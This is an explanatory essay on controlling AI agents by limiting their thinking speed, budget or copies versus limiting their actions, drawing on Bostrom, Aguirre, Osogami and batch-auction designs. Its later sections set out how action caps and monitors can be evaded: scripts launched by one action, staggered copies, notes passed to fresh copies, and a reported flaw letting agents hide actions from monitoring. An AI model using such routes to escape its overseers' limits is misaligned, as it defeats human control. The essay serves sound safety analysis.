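# Limiting how fast an AI thinks versus limiting how fast it acts

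## Two speeds: how fast an AI computes and how often it acts

An AI system that carries out a task over many steps computes what to do next and then takes actions, such as sending a message, changing a file, placing an order or moving a robot's arm. People who want to keep such a system under control can slow down either the computing or the acting. They can limit the computing, so that each decision takes longer to reach or rests on less work. Or they can limit the acting, so that decisions take effect only after a delay or only a few times a day, however quickly the system reaches them. Both measures apply to a system that is already running and have little to do with slowing the development of AI.

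Thinking, or deliberation, is the computation inside an AI system that selects an action. It changes nothing outside the system. An action is an output that changes something outside the system or brings new information into it. Looking up a web page is therefore an action, even though the page doesn't change. A thinking limit restricts how fast or how long a system computes, or how many copies of it run. An action limit restricts how often, how widely or how soon the system's actions take effect.

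### The agent loop

Most AI agents today are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Text alone can't carry out an action, so engineers turn the model into an agent by adding a second program, the harness, which finds commands in the text, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, the company's programming agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, the body of instructions that goes to the model, and the model generates a response, a step that engineers call inference. Often the response contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces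 an ordinary message to the user, which returns control to the user. A single user request can set off many rounds. Because the commands can change files on the user's machine, the main output is often the code that the agent wrote or edited along the way, as OpenAI points out, rather than the closing message.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer for software engineers, gives the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a login module. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and run the tests once more. The model does the reasoning at each step, and the harness does everything else, including managing permissions.

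Between one command and the next, many models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through the problem before settling on a step. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes thinking of this kind after each tool result, and an "effort" setting by which a developer makes it longer or shorter. (Earlier Claude models took a fixed maximum of reasoning tokens, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains; Claude Opus 5.5 rejects such a number, according to Anthropic.)

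An agent of this kind therefore has an internal speed, the rate at which the model generates tokens, and an external speed, the rate at which it makes tool calls. Without limits on either, the two rise and fall together. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second and spends 3,000 tokens of reasoning on each command, and the commands themselves take no time to run. The agent then acts every thirty seconds, or 120 times an hour, and on hardware twice as fast it acts 240 times an hour. If the operator adds a rule to the harness that ten minutes must pass between commands, the agent acts six times an hour on either machine. On the slower machine, this cuts the number of actions by a factor of twenty. But if the operator lets the model reason for the whole ten minutes, it could also spend 60,000 tokens on each command, twenty times as many as before, without delaying any command further.

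The two speeds are partly linked. The model must generate each command before the agent can send it, so a slow enough model makes the agent slow to issue commands. Even then, a single command can start a script that sends thousands of requests with no further inference. An agent that seldom acts, on the other hand, may still have a very fast model.

### Three forms of superintelligence

How much an AI would gain from computing faster depends on what kind of advantage speed is. The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, only much faster.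 A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

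By Bostrom's figures, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on his book, a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is a little over nine hundred years, so this is about right.) Such speedups are at least conceivable because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. Trazzi and Yampolskiy rightly add that clock speed alone is a poor guide to performance, and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel.

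Running an AI faster and running more copies of it are not fully interchangeable. In the reading group's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only somewhat sooner than one. More workers help most when a task can be split into parts. Capping the speed of each copy therefore has different effects from capping the number of copies.

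Neither kind of speed limit reduces the quality of an AI's thinking. If a system can find a plan that no human would have found, halving its tokens per second delays the plan and making it wait a day between actions slows the plan's execution, but neither makes the plan worse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that under their own proposal, an AI on restricted hardware could be human-level in speed and still qualitatively superintelligent. Capping the total computation for a decision is different, because less reasoning can mean a worse answer. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires a system to be "at least as fast as a human mind", so a brilliant system that ran slower than a person would strictly fall outside it, but that would not be enough to stop it being a worry.

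Bostrom also holds that each of the three forms could lead to the others. For example, a slow system of high quality might design a fast one. In his terms, the three have the same indirect reach, but their direct reach differs because each is good at different tasks.

### Four combinations

Because the thought behind each action and the rate of action can vary separately, there are four cases.

| | Acts often | Acts seldom |
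|---|---|---|
| **Little thought per action** | A faulty trading program that sends a stream of orders by a fixed rule | A thermostat that compares two temperatures and switches a boiler a few times an hour |
| **Much thought per action** | A coding agent that reasons before each command and runs commands all day without approval | A chess engine in a correspondence game, with days for every move |

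Slower computing would do little to limit the trading program's damage unless it also delayed the orders. The program computes very little, and the damage comes from the number of orders and the money behind them. By contrast, the rules already limit the chess engine to one move every few days, and if anything the wait improves its moves. The slow pace helps an opponent only if they use the days better than the engine does.

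A system in the engine's position can do a great deal of computation between actions without seeming slow. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, an early paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considers an AI shut off from the world except for the questions people ask it. Such an AI could think through every response thoroughly, and go through all the relevant data, with no delay that a human would notice.

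The coding agent is the hard case because either limit would change what it does for its users and make it less useful to them. It is also the commercially interesting case. The thermostat needs neither limit and is included only to complete the two-by-two comparison.

### From stunting to control

The idea of slowing an AI for safety is older than the agents it would now apply to. Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into those that shape what it wants and those that restrict what it can do. The restrictions include boxing and stunting. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary from the same reading group, describes boxing as minimizing the AI's interaction with the outside world and stunting as limiting its capabilities. Danaher (2014), writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives slow hardware, less memory and a narrow range of data as examples of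 stunting. He also divides an AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it and an actuator through which it affects the world. Slow hardware limits the processor. Boxing limits the sensor and the actuator, though it mainly restricts which channels exist and less how often the AI may use them.

Bostrom thought stunting posed a dilemma, because an AI stunted too much is just more dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. Boxing has a similar drawback, since an AI that cannot affect the world is of little use. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post, nevertheless asks why anyone should build a godlike system and then work hard to restrain it, when slower processors, less memory and throttled code might keep it near human level from the start. The post also raises the obvious objection that nobody knows how much computing power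 is enough, or how far above human level an AI becomes dangerous.

In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to answer that objection by using humans as the standard. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability at that task. Their recommendations include a cap on operations per second, a very small working memory, and delays that grow with the complexity of a choice, as they do in people. They would also copy human biases, including the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take. They argue that an AI with this bias could not successfully plan a takeover. That is hard to accept as it stands, because people with the same bias still finish many projects.

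They are more persuasive about the weaknesses of their hardware limits. Evolution did not make the brain an optimal computer, so a machine that performs fewer operations per second than a brain might still think better. Hardware limits also fail if the AI can buy computing power online. Buying is an action, so even this proposal, which is about as pure a thinking limit as the literature offers, needs an action limit to work.

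*Slowed ASI* (Leong, 2024), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), went further in the same direction. It treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and number of agents, and proposes raising quality while lowering speed and number by as much or more. Its example is a plant that takes thirty or forty years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took him about ten. To make the slowness permanent, the post suggests running the AI on something that cannot be sped up past a certain point, such as computers made of DNA or of oscillating chemical reactions. It argues that a boxed superintelligence could still outwit its guards, whereas people could watch a slowed one and step in. The proposal depends heavily on the formula for total intelligence, which has no evidence behind it. If quality means being able to think of things that people cannot, no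 reduction in speed cancels it out, and watching a slow process helps only those who understand it. The discussion under the post produced a sensible experiment, in which a weaker model running fast tries to supervise a stronger one running slowly.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for restricting what a system can do and know ahead of restricting its intelligence. Luuk defines control as the actions a system can carry out given its permissions, tools and access. He argues that control can do harm with very little intelligence behind it, as when leaders of ordinary ability inherited autocratic states and caused enormous suffering. Limiting intelligence would not prevent that kind of harm, or harm from a system that merely follows known recipes. Luuk supports this argument with a mathematical model and simulations.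 He recommends approvals, rate limits and mandatory delays for consequential actions, along with restrictions on what a system can know. He concedes that the protection is weaker in purely digital settings, where a test or a transfer takes almost no time.

Bostrom's book included both boxing and stunting, so these proposals do not show a steady shift from one limit to the other. They leave two questions open. The first is whether an AI that thinks for long stretches at machine speed, but acts only as often as its overseers permit, can still bring about something they would have blocked had they understood the plan. The overseers are the people, with their tools, who can inspect, block or undo what the AI does. The second question is which dangers each limit reduces and which it leaves unchanged.

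## Limits on thinking: speed, budget and number of copies

Slowing an AI's thinking can mean capping any of four quantities. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes successive steps of reasoning, which for a language model means tokens per second. The thinking budget is the total computation the operator allows for one decision, however long it takes. The number of copies is how many instances run at once, and throughput is the computation per second across all of them.

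Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning to work out a plan. This takes about 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second and 2.8 hours at 10 tokens per second. The slower speed doesn't make the plan worse, provided nothing relevant changes in the meantime, although a second run could give a different plan because most models choose their tokens partly at random. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model does only a fiftieth of the reasoning and produces a different plan, probably a worse one.

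It also produces that plan much sooner, after 20 seconds at the higher speed. An agent that stops at 2,000 tokens could act 180 times an hour, while one that reasons for 100,000 tokens would act fewer than four times. An operator who caps only the budget may therefore end up with an agent that acts more often and less carefully. The cap is also easy to get around, even by accident. If the agent keeps notes from one decision to the next, fifty decisions of 2,000 tokens add up to the 100,000-token deliberation that the operator meant to rule out.

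Ten copies at 10 tokens per second have the same throughput as one copy at 100, but they are slower at work that must be done in sequence. After about 17 minutes, the single copy has finished a chain of 100,000 tokens in which every step could build on all the earlier ones, while each of the ten copies is only 10,000 tokens into its own chain. This hardly matters if the job is to check ten contracts for a certain clause, because the ten copies finish at about the same time as the one. If the job is a 100,000-token proof in which each step needs the one before it, the slower copies take about 2.8 hours, however many the operator adds. Extra copies can still help a little by trying different openings, so that the operator can keep the most promising.

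### Why clock rate is a poor measure

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) shows why comparing the clock speed of a graphics processor (GPU) with the rate at which neurons fire doesn't establish that an AI thinks millions of times faster than a person. GPUs, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, tick about a billion times a second.

One tick is too short for any useful work. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small it is, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that the chip must do one after the other. That makes 200 multiplications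 of 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds per token, which gives a ceiling of 50 tokens per second. This ceiling applies only to successive tokens in one request. The hardware can work on many requests at once, so its total throughput is far higher.

Erdil concluded that there was no meaningful sense in which the models of the time thought faster than people, though they were much better at working in parallel. The argument about clock rates still holds, but the conclusion is out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate. Dividing 750 by 14 puts the standard rate at about 54, close to Erdil's ceiling of 50. That ceiling reflected how GPUs handled large models, whereas the new service runs on chips from Cerebras, which designs hardware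 for fast inference. A commenter under Erdil's post had already suggested that chips of this type could drastically cut the delay per token.

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimates that a model needs about 7 tokens per second to keep up with human thought. By that estimate, Ultrafast is about a hundred times faster than a person, but the comparison is rough because human thought isn't measured in tokens.

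| | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace, as Aguirre estimates it | 7 | 4 hours |
| Large model on GPUs, as Erdil estimates it | 50 | 33 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | under 1 minute 40 seconds |

The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), which describes a smaller version of the company's GPT-5.3-Codex programming model. The smaller model is faster but performs worse. It scores 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while the larger one scores 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) promises that Ultrafast mode reaches its full speed with no loss of quality. Anthropic makes the same promise for its "fast mode", which runs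 the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, but the claims are plausible because the model's weights stay the same and only the machinery around them changes. They also support the point about the 2.8-hour plan, because they imply that an operator can slow a model down without making it less intelligent.

A cap on tokens per second therefore doesn't limit how much each token contributes to the AI's thinking. An operator under such a cap has a good reason to switch to the largest model available and to get more out of every token.

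### Skill that is already in the weights

All four caps apply while a model runs, so none of them removes what training has already put into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Aguirre's 2023 essay gives an estimate of 2×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Erdil estimates that a leading model uses between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP to produce one token. By these estimates, even the first token of an answer draws on training that took at least twenty trillion times as much computation as producing that token.

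A strong chess player in a blitz game with three seconds per move can't calculate much, but she still beats most people because years of study have taught her which moves to look at. In the same way, a model that learned in training how to write a type of malicious program can write a 2,000-token version in a little over three minutes at 10 tokens per second, without deliberating first. Thinking limits work best against long plans that the system has to work out from scratch and least well against anything it has practised.

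To test the proposal for slow hardware he made in *Slowed ASI*, Leong chose a language model that reasons in text before it acts. He explains in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* that programs trained to play games choose a move in a single quick step, with most of their intelligence "cached" in the trained policy, so slowing them as they play would probably change little. Reasoning models depend more on computation at run time, so a limit on thinking can affect them more. But developers can train a new model on the results of another model's long deliberations, and the new model may then produce in a few hundred tokens what took the old one a hundred thousand. A cap that counts only the tokens of the final answer leaves out that earlier computation.

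### The two limits are not symmetrical

If a thinking limit holds an agent to *r* tokens per second and the agent needs *b* tokens of new reasoning for each action, it can take at most *r*/*b* actions per second. If the operator also requires at least *I* seconds between actions, the maximum rate is the smaller of *r*/*b* and 1/*I*, and the agent can generate up to *r* × *I* tokens of reasoning in each interval.

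Lowering *r* reduces the thought available for each action, but it reduces the rate of fresh actions only if thinking is the bottleneck. Raising *I* increases the thought available for each action without slowing the agent's thinking.

The agent in the earlier example reasons for 3,000 tokens per command and must wait ten minutes between commands. If the operator slows it from 100 tokens per second to 10, those 3,000 tokens take five minutes, so it still acts six times an hour. But the most it can reason between commands drops from 60,000 tokens to 6,000. When the deadline is fixed, a cap on serial speed therefore also caps the budget. The same happens wherever events continue while the system thinks, as in a financial market or the real-time strategy game that Leong used for his test. The claim that a slower model produces the same plan holds only when the model can take as long as it likes.

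Limiting how fast an AI thinks also doesn't slow a script that is already running or orders already in a queue. In Leong's test, the game kept carrying out queued orders while the slowed model was still composing its next message. A slowed system may come to depend on this kind of automation. One commenter on the test pointed out that a slow player would probably build automated defences, which react in real time without orders, and concentrate on the economy and grand strategy. If so, a thinking limit pushes a capable agent towards releasing larger batches of actions at once, which are harder to stop halfway. An action limit can slow the batch if it applies to the script's actions and not just to the command that started it.

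An action limit directly addresses the risk of a fast series of harmful actions, while a thinking limit does so only sometimes. But if the concern is how much planning goes into each action, an action limit alone makes the problem slightly worse.

### Caps at the level of the human brain

The published proposals cap different quantities, and their figures vary widely. Trazzi and Yampolskiy base their cap on computing speed on Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would make the system take at least as long as a person does to process a complex image, about 100 milliseconds. Its working memory would hold two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. For long-term storage, they use Alan Turing's guess that ten million bits, a little over a megabyte, might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. They call anything above about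 10 gigabytes unsafe. A compressed copy of the English Wikipedia takes up about 12 gigabytes, and they think permanent access to it would make the system superintelligent in the sense of having all human knowledge available.

The limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second is very loose. At Erdil's figure of up to 10¹² FLOP per token, it would allow a large language model at least 100,000 tokens per second in total. The storage limit of 10 gigabytes is much stricter. At the usual precision of 16 bits per weight, it leaves room for only five billion weights, whereas a model the size of GPT-3 has 175 billion and takes up 350 gigabytes. The storage limit is also the only part of the scheme that affects stored skill, because it restricts how much a model can retain from training. Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that it may be impossible to build anything generally intelligent under such constraints, and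 that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

### Aguirre's hard limits

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to set hard limits on computation to prevent superintelligence. No AI output could have more than 10²⁷ FLOP behind it, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Any model over either limit would be illegal until an international agreement raised the cap. He argues that speed should be limited because people can't control something that runs much faster than they do. He asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company where everyone else works a hundred times as fast.

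An output's total computation includes every computation that could have changed it, including training. If one model learned from another, the other model's training counts too. This prevents developers from avoiding the limit by moving deliberation into training. The rate, which Aguirre calls the Inference Compute Rate, is the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time since the previous one. For a single model working steadily, this rate roughly equals the computing speed of the cluster it runs on.

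This rate is throughput, one of the four quantities, and the cap on it is far too high to keep an AI at a human pace. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second allows a hundred million tokens per second, enough for more than 130,000 copies at Ultrafast speed. The cap also doesn't limit serial speed, since one copy can run as fast as its chips allow and stay far below it. The limit on total computation acts as a large thinking budget. A system running at the maximum rate would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or somewhat less once its training is counted.

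The 2023 version of the essay was closer to a true speed limit. It estimated human text processing at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, used 10¹⁶ as an example of a cutoff, and suggested enforcing the cap through a minimum time between successive computations. Narrow components could run at any speed, and only the most powerful and general ones would have to stay near human speed. The 2025 limit is ten thousand times higher than that example. It is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that unless such a cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent a general AI strong enough to cause serious disruption. He relies on strict legal liability and licensing to prevent that.

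The essay's enforcement tools would also suit tighter caps. AI chips could carry a security feature that makes them stop after a set amount of computation until a remote "governor" renews their licence. The chips could also block connections to chips outside an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster, or prevent a model from running above a set speed. Aguirre thinks governments could verify all this without inspecting anyone's data or models, because a handful of companies make the relevant hardware.

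### Slowness that nobody can switch off

A legal cap or a software setting lasts only as long as someone enforces it, so Leong prefers computing media that can't be sped up. *Slowed ASI* lists computers based on DNA, oscillating chemical reactions, enzymes, and the movement of molecules across biological membranes. He doesn't trust slow silicon, because calculators from the 1960s already multiplied faster than any person, and some future algorithm might let a 1980s machine match GPT-4's performance.

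A commenter suggested that it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. Leong agreed that this would make a good experiment, but he thought that a slow environment on a fast machine would make escape easier. To escape, an AI in a chemical medium would first have to write a version of itself for normal hardware. But Leong also thought that training would probably have to start on normal hardware, with a transfer to the slow medium later. The fast version would therefore exist first, and its developers would have to keep it secure or destroy it. The proposal also gives no target speed. And a slow medium may still have high throughput. DNA computing attracts researchers because a test tube can run an enormous number of reactions at once.

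### Measurement, efficiency and usefulness

It is far from clear how many FLOP per second would correspond to human speed. Aguirre's 2023 estimate relied partly on a leaked document about GPT-4 that gives 560 trillion FLOP per token. The top of Erdil's range for leading models is one trillion. At 7 tokens per second, human pace would be about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP per second using the leaked figure and at most 7×10¹² using Erdil's. Aguirre also reasoned from the 128 chips reportedly needed to run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed, but a cluster like that serves many users at once, so its total speed is a poor measure of how fast any one line of thought runs. For the brain itself, Erdil's estimate differs a hundredfold from Trazzi and Yampolskiy's.

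Aguirre replies that inspectors can at least count computation. He proposes that a standards body define the method and that companies start with good-faith estimates, then move to totals that the chips certify cryptographically. This is a fair answer to doubts about whether a cap is enforceable, but it doesn't show that the cap tracks speed of thought. Aguirre himself calls total computation a very imperfect proxy for capability.

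Efficiency is the more serious problem. A study Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models followed the same trend, a system under a fixed cap could do about a hundred times as much after five years. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) claims that its mid-sized Terra model matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, though price is only a loose guide to computation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could raise the effective amount of computation by about twelve orders of magnitude. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a forum post, gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could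 run a human-level AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The post acknowledges how uncertain this estimate is. If it is right, Aguirre's rate limit would allow a single system as much computation as about 300,000 such machines.

Aguirre proposes that an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve, and he presents the scheme as a way to gain time. But lower caps and faster chips would eventually bring consumer hardware under the rules, and he accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain. Hardware progress affects caps measured in tokens less, because cheaper computation doesn't change how many tokens a model has generated. However, better training weakens these caps by letting a model do more with each token.

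Limits on thinking would also have drawbacks for users, some of whom plainly value speed highly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported that it cost six times the normal price for a model running 2.5 times as fast. Aguirre replies that most of what people want from AI doesn't need systems above his limits. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He grants that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback, but he argues that humanity can raise the limits once it knows how to do so safely.

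That defence fits his own very high caps, but users would immediately notice a serial speed limit of 10 tokens per second, and it would affect some more than others. A programmer who now waits thirty seconds for 3,000 tokens of reasoning would wait five minutes, while a research job left to run overnight would still finish by morning.

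## Limits on action, and what counts as one

Action limits take six main forms. Suppose an agent issues refunds for an online shop and, without a limit, could send one every second.

| Rule for the refund agent | What the rule bounds | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| At most 60 refunds an hour | Count per unit of time | Send all 60 in one minute |
| At least a minute between refunds (an interval) | Count and bunching | Send a single refund of a million euros |
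| No refund above €100 | Size | Send 3,600 refunds an hour, worth €360,000 |
| Every refund takes effect 24 hours later | How soon the shop loses the money | Send 3,600 an hour, all of which go through a day later if nobody looks |
| A person approves each refund (an approval gate) | Which refunds go through | Anything the person approves |
| A person must step in after 50 refunds | Length of an unsupervised sequence | Send 50 refunds of any size in under a minute |

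A cap on the number of actions and a minimum interval between them can allow the same hourly total, but only the cap allows bursts. If an agent may send 60 refunds each clock hour, it can send 60 at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played under a cap on the number of actions. A one-minute interval between refunds would prevent all bursts, including harmless ones. A shop that recalled a faulty kettle would then need more than eight hours to refund 500 customers.

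A cap on size needs a unit, such as euros per refund or files per deletion. If the unit is the number of people, accounts or machines that one action affects, it is a cap on reach. With a cap on size and a minimum interval between actions, the operator can calculate the largest possible loss. If the overseers need a time *D* to stop an agent that goes wrong, the loss is at most (*D*/*I* + 1) × *S*, where *I* is the interval and *S* is the maximum size. For the refund agent, with *D* at one hour, the maximum is 61 refunds, or €6,100.

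An hour is a realistic figure, and may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI now monitors its strongest models when they use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the first 30 minutes begin only when something looks suspicious, which may be long after the first harmful action.

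If actions take effect only after a delay longer than *D*, the loss can fall to zero, because the overseers can cancel everything still pending. An approval gate, unlike a delay, blocks actions until someone approves them. If the overseers are away for the weekend, a 24-hour delay lets Friday night's refunds through, while a gate holds them until Monday. The gate is safer but more annoying, and it protects only as well as the reviewer understands the requests, which nobody can do at 3,600 an hour.

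### A cap on unsupervised steps

The last rule in the table does not involve time. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposed using the length of unsupervised action sequences as a basis for regulation. Osogami argues that developers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can exclude plainly dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and leave only actions that are harmless on their own in normal circumstances. A combination of a few such actions is probably not much worse, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimized it towards a goal.

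Under his simplest rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe. If the agent hasn't finished after *T* actions, it either shuts down or consults a person and continues under careful supervision. Developers would give a regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how they count actions, and their evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

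Osogami suggests counting steps that have tangible effects, such as calls to other software and interactions with machines or people. He would not count individual tokens or changes to the agent's internal state. An agent could therefore reason for a month between two counted steps without using any of its allowance.

Recent models lend some support to the concern about long sequences. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction and returned control to the user, while the new one often kept trying. Stopping had accidentally limited the length of the earlier models' sequences, and a formal cap would restore that limit.

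The evidence is the weak point, because nobody can test every sequence of actions. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps. At best, a developer can show that the sequences earlier agents chose did no great harm, but a more capable agent may choose different ones. The evidence is therefore specific to the model as well as to the sequence length, whereas Osogami wants a rule that holds however the agent was built.

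Osogami also judges a sequence of actions without regard to the situation it starts in. Selling a thousand shares ten times is routine on a calm day but may add to a panic on a bad one. He accepts this as a practical compromise because nobody can observe the full state of the world, but he would at least require a sequence to be safe from any normal starting point.

The obvious alternative is to measure effects directly, and researchers have proposed impact measures to do this. One of them, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making previously reachable situations unreachable. Another, attainable utility, tracks how much the agent's actions change its ability to achieve goals other than its own. Osogami objects that these measures require someone to observe the state of the environment, and that they apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, which are toy environments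 made of squares. He is probably right that regulators couldn't use them yet. The advantage of counting is that a computer can do it, though the count is only loosely related to the harm.

### Batch auctions

A detailed proposal for slowing action without limiting computation comes from finance. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that exchanges should hold auctions at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one at a time.

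On most exchanges, a computer handles orders continuously, in the sequence they arrive. When the price of a fund changes in one market, the price of a nearly identical fund elsewhere is briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach it makes an almost riskless profit. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, explains that price correlations between related assets break down completely over very short times, so these opportunities keep appearing. Traders buy ever faster equipment to be first. The opportunities stay roughly constant despite this race, so the spending continues.

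In a batch auction, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive during the interval and sets one price for all of them. Suppose three people each want to buy 100 shares and will pay up to €10.05, €10.02 and €9.99. Three others each want to sell 100 and will accept no less than €9.98, €10.01 and €10.04. At any price between €10.01 and €10.02, two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade, so the exchange picks a price in that range and they trade 200 shares. It makes no difference which of the six orders arrived first.

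This removes almost all the advantage of being slightly faster. On a continuous exchange, a firm that receives news a ten-thousandth of a second before its rival wins every race. With auctions every tenth of a second, the faster firm gets into an earlier auction only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the cut-off, which happens about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, both firms' orders fall into the same auction, and the firm that offers the better price wins.

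The rule does not limit computation. The interval is a tenth of a second, which is "very fast, but a long time for a computer", according to the slides. A processor with two billion cycles a second gets through 200 million of them in that time, and a trading firm may use them all. But the rule reduces how much the firm gains from finishing early, so a limit on action can reduce the demand for fast thinking without restricting it.

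People can't review anything in an interval this short, since just pressing a button takes longer. The interval also doesn't cap the number or size of orders, so a faulty program could still put thousands into a single auction. In a letter to a US market regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would make markets deeper and therefore probably less vulnerable to small flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within moments. They derived this from the design of the auction, and it is much less certain than the arithmetic about the speed race.

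For AI agents, the most useful feature of the design is that the exchange applies the interval, so it covers every order, whether a person, a model or a script sent it. A rule in one agent's harness covers only that agent and puts it at a disadvantage against rivals without the rule.

### Why counting fails

A limit on actions counted in the harness is easy to defeat because one permitted action can set off any number of others. An agent allowed six actions an hour can use one to upload a program that sends ten thousand emails, and the harness records only the upload. If the company's mail server also keeps a count, it records ten thousand messages and can hold most of them back. But if the agent uploads the program to a rented machine with its own mail software, neither counter records the emails.

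A tight cap on actions makes an agent more likely to combine several chores into one action, even if it has no bad intentions. An agent with six actions an hour and a long list of chores will get the most done by fitting as many as possible into each action. The overseers then have fewer actions to inspect, but each is larger and harder to understand than the small steps it replaced.

Running more copies defeats a cap just as easily. If each copy must wait ten minutes between actions, a hundred copies with staggered starts can together act every six seconds. A cap on sequence length has the same weakness, because an agent that has used its fifty steps can leave notes for a fresh copy, whose count starts at zero. Osogami raises a similar objection to limits on computation, that the results of one run can be stored and used in another, so it is unclear where a single run ends. The objection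 applies equally to his own action sequences.

Osogami proposes counting the connected actions of all cooperating agents together, as one "action graph". A central controller can do this for the agents it directs. Agents without a controller would have to tell one another what they had done. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without knowing it.

Copies can cause trouble even if they never cooperate. Osogami notes that when many copies of an agent search at random for a solution, one of them is more likely to find a loophole and break an important constraint. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is 63%. Every copy could stay within its own cap, and if a hundred different customers run them, no single operator knows the total number of actions.

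A count also depends on the counter recording every action. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit, but this relies heavily on the system being controlled. A separate monitor is better but can fail too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems. They found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

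Caps on the number of actions still work well where every action of a certain kind has to pass through one system, such as a bank's payment system, and the system's operator can also limit the size of each action. But they work badly as a general limit on an agent that can write and run its own programs.

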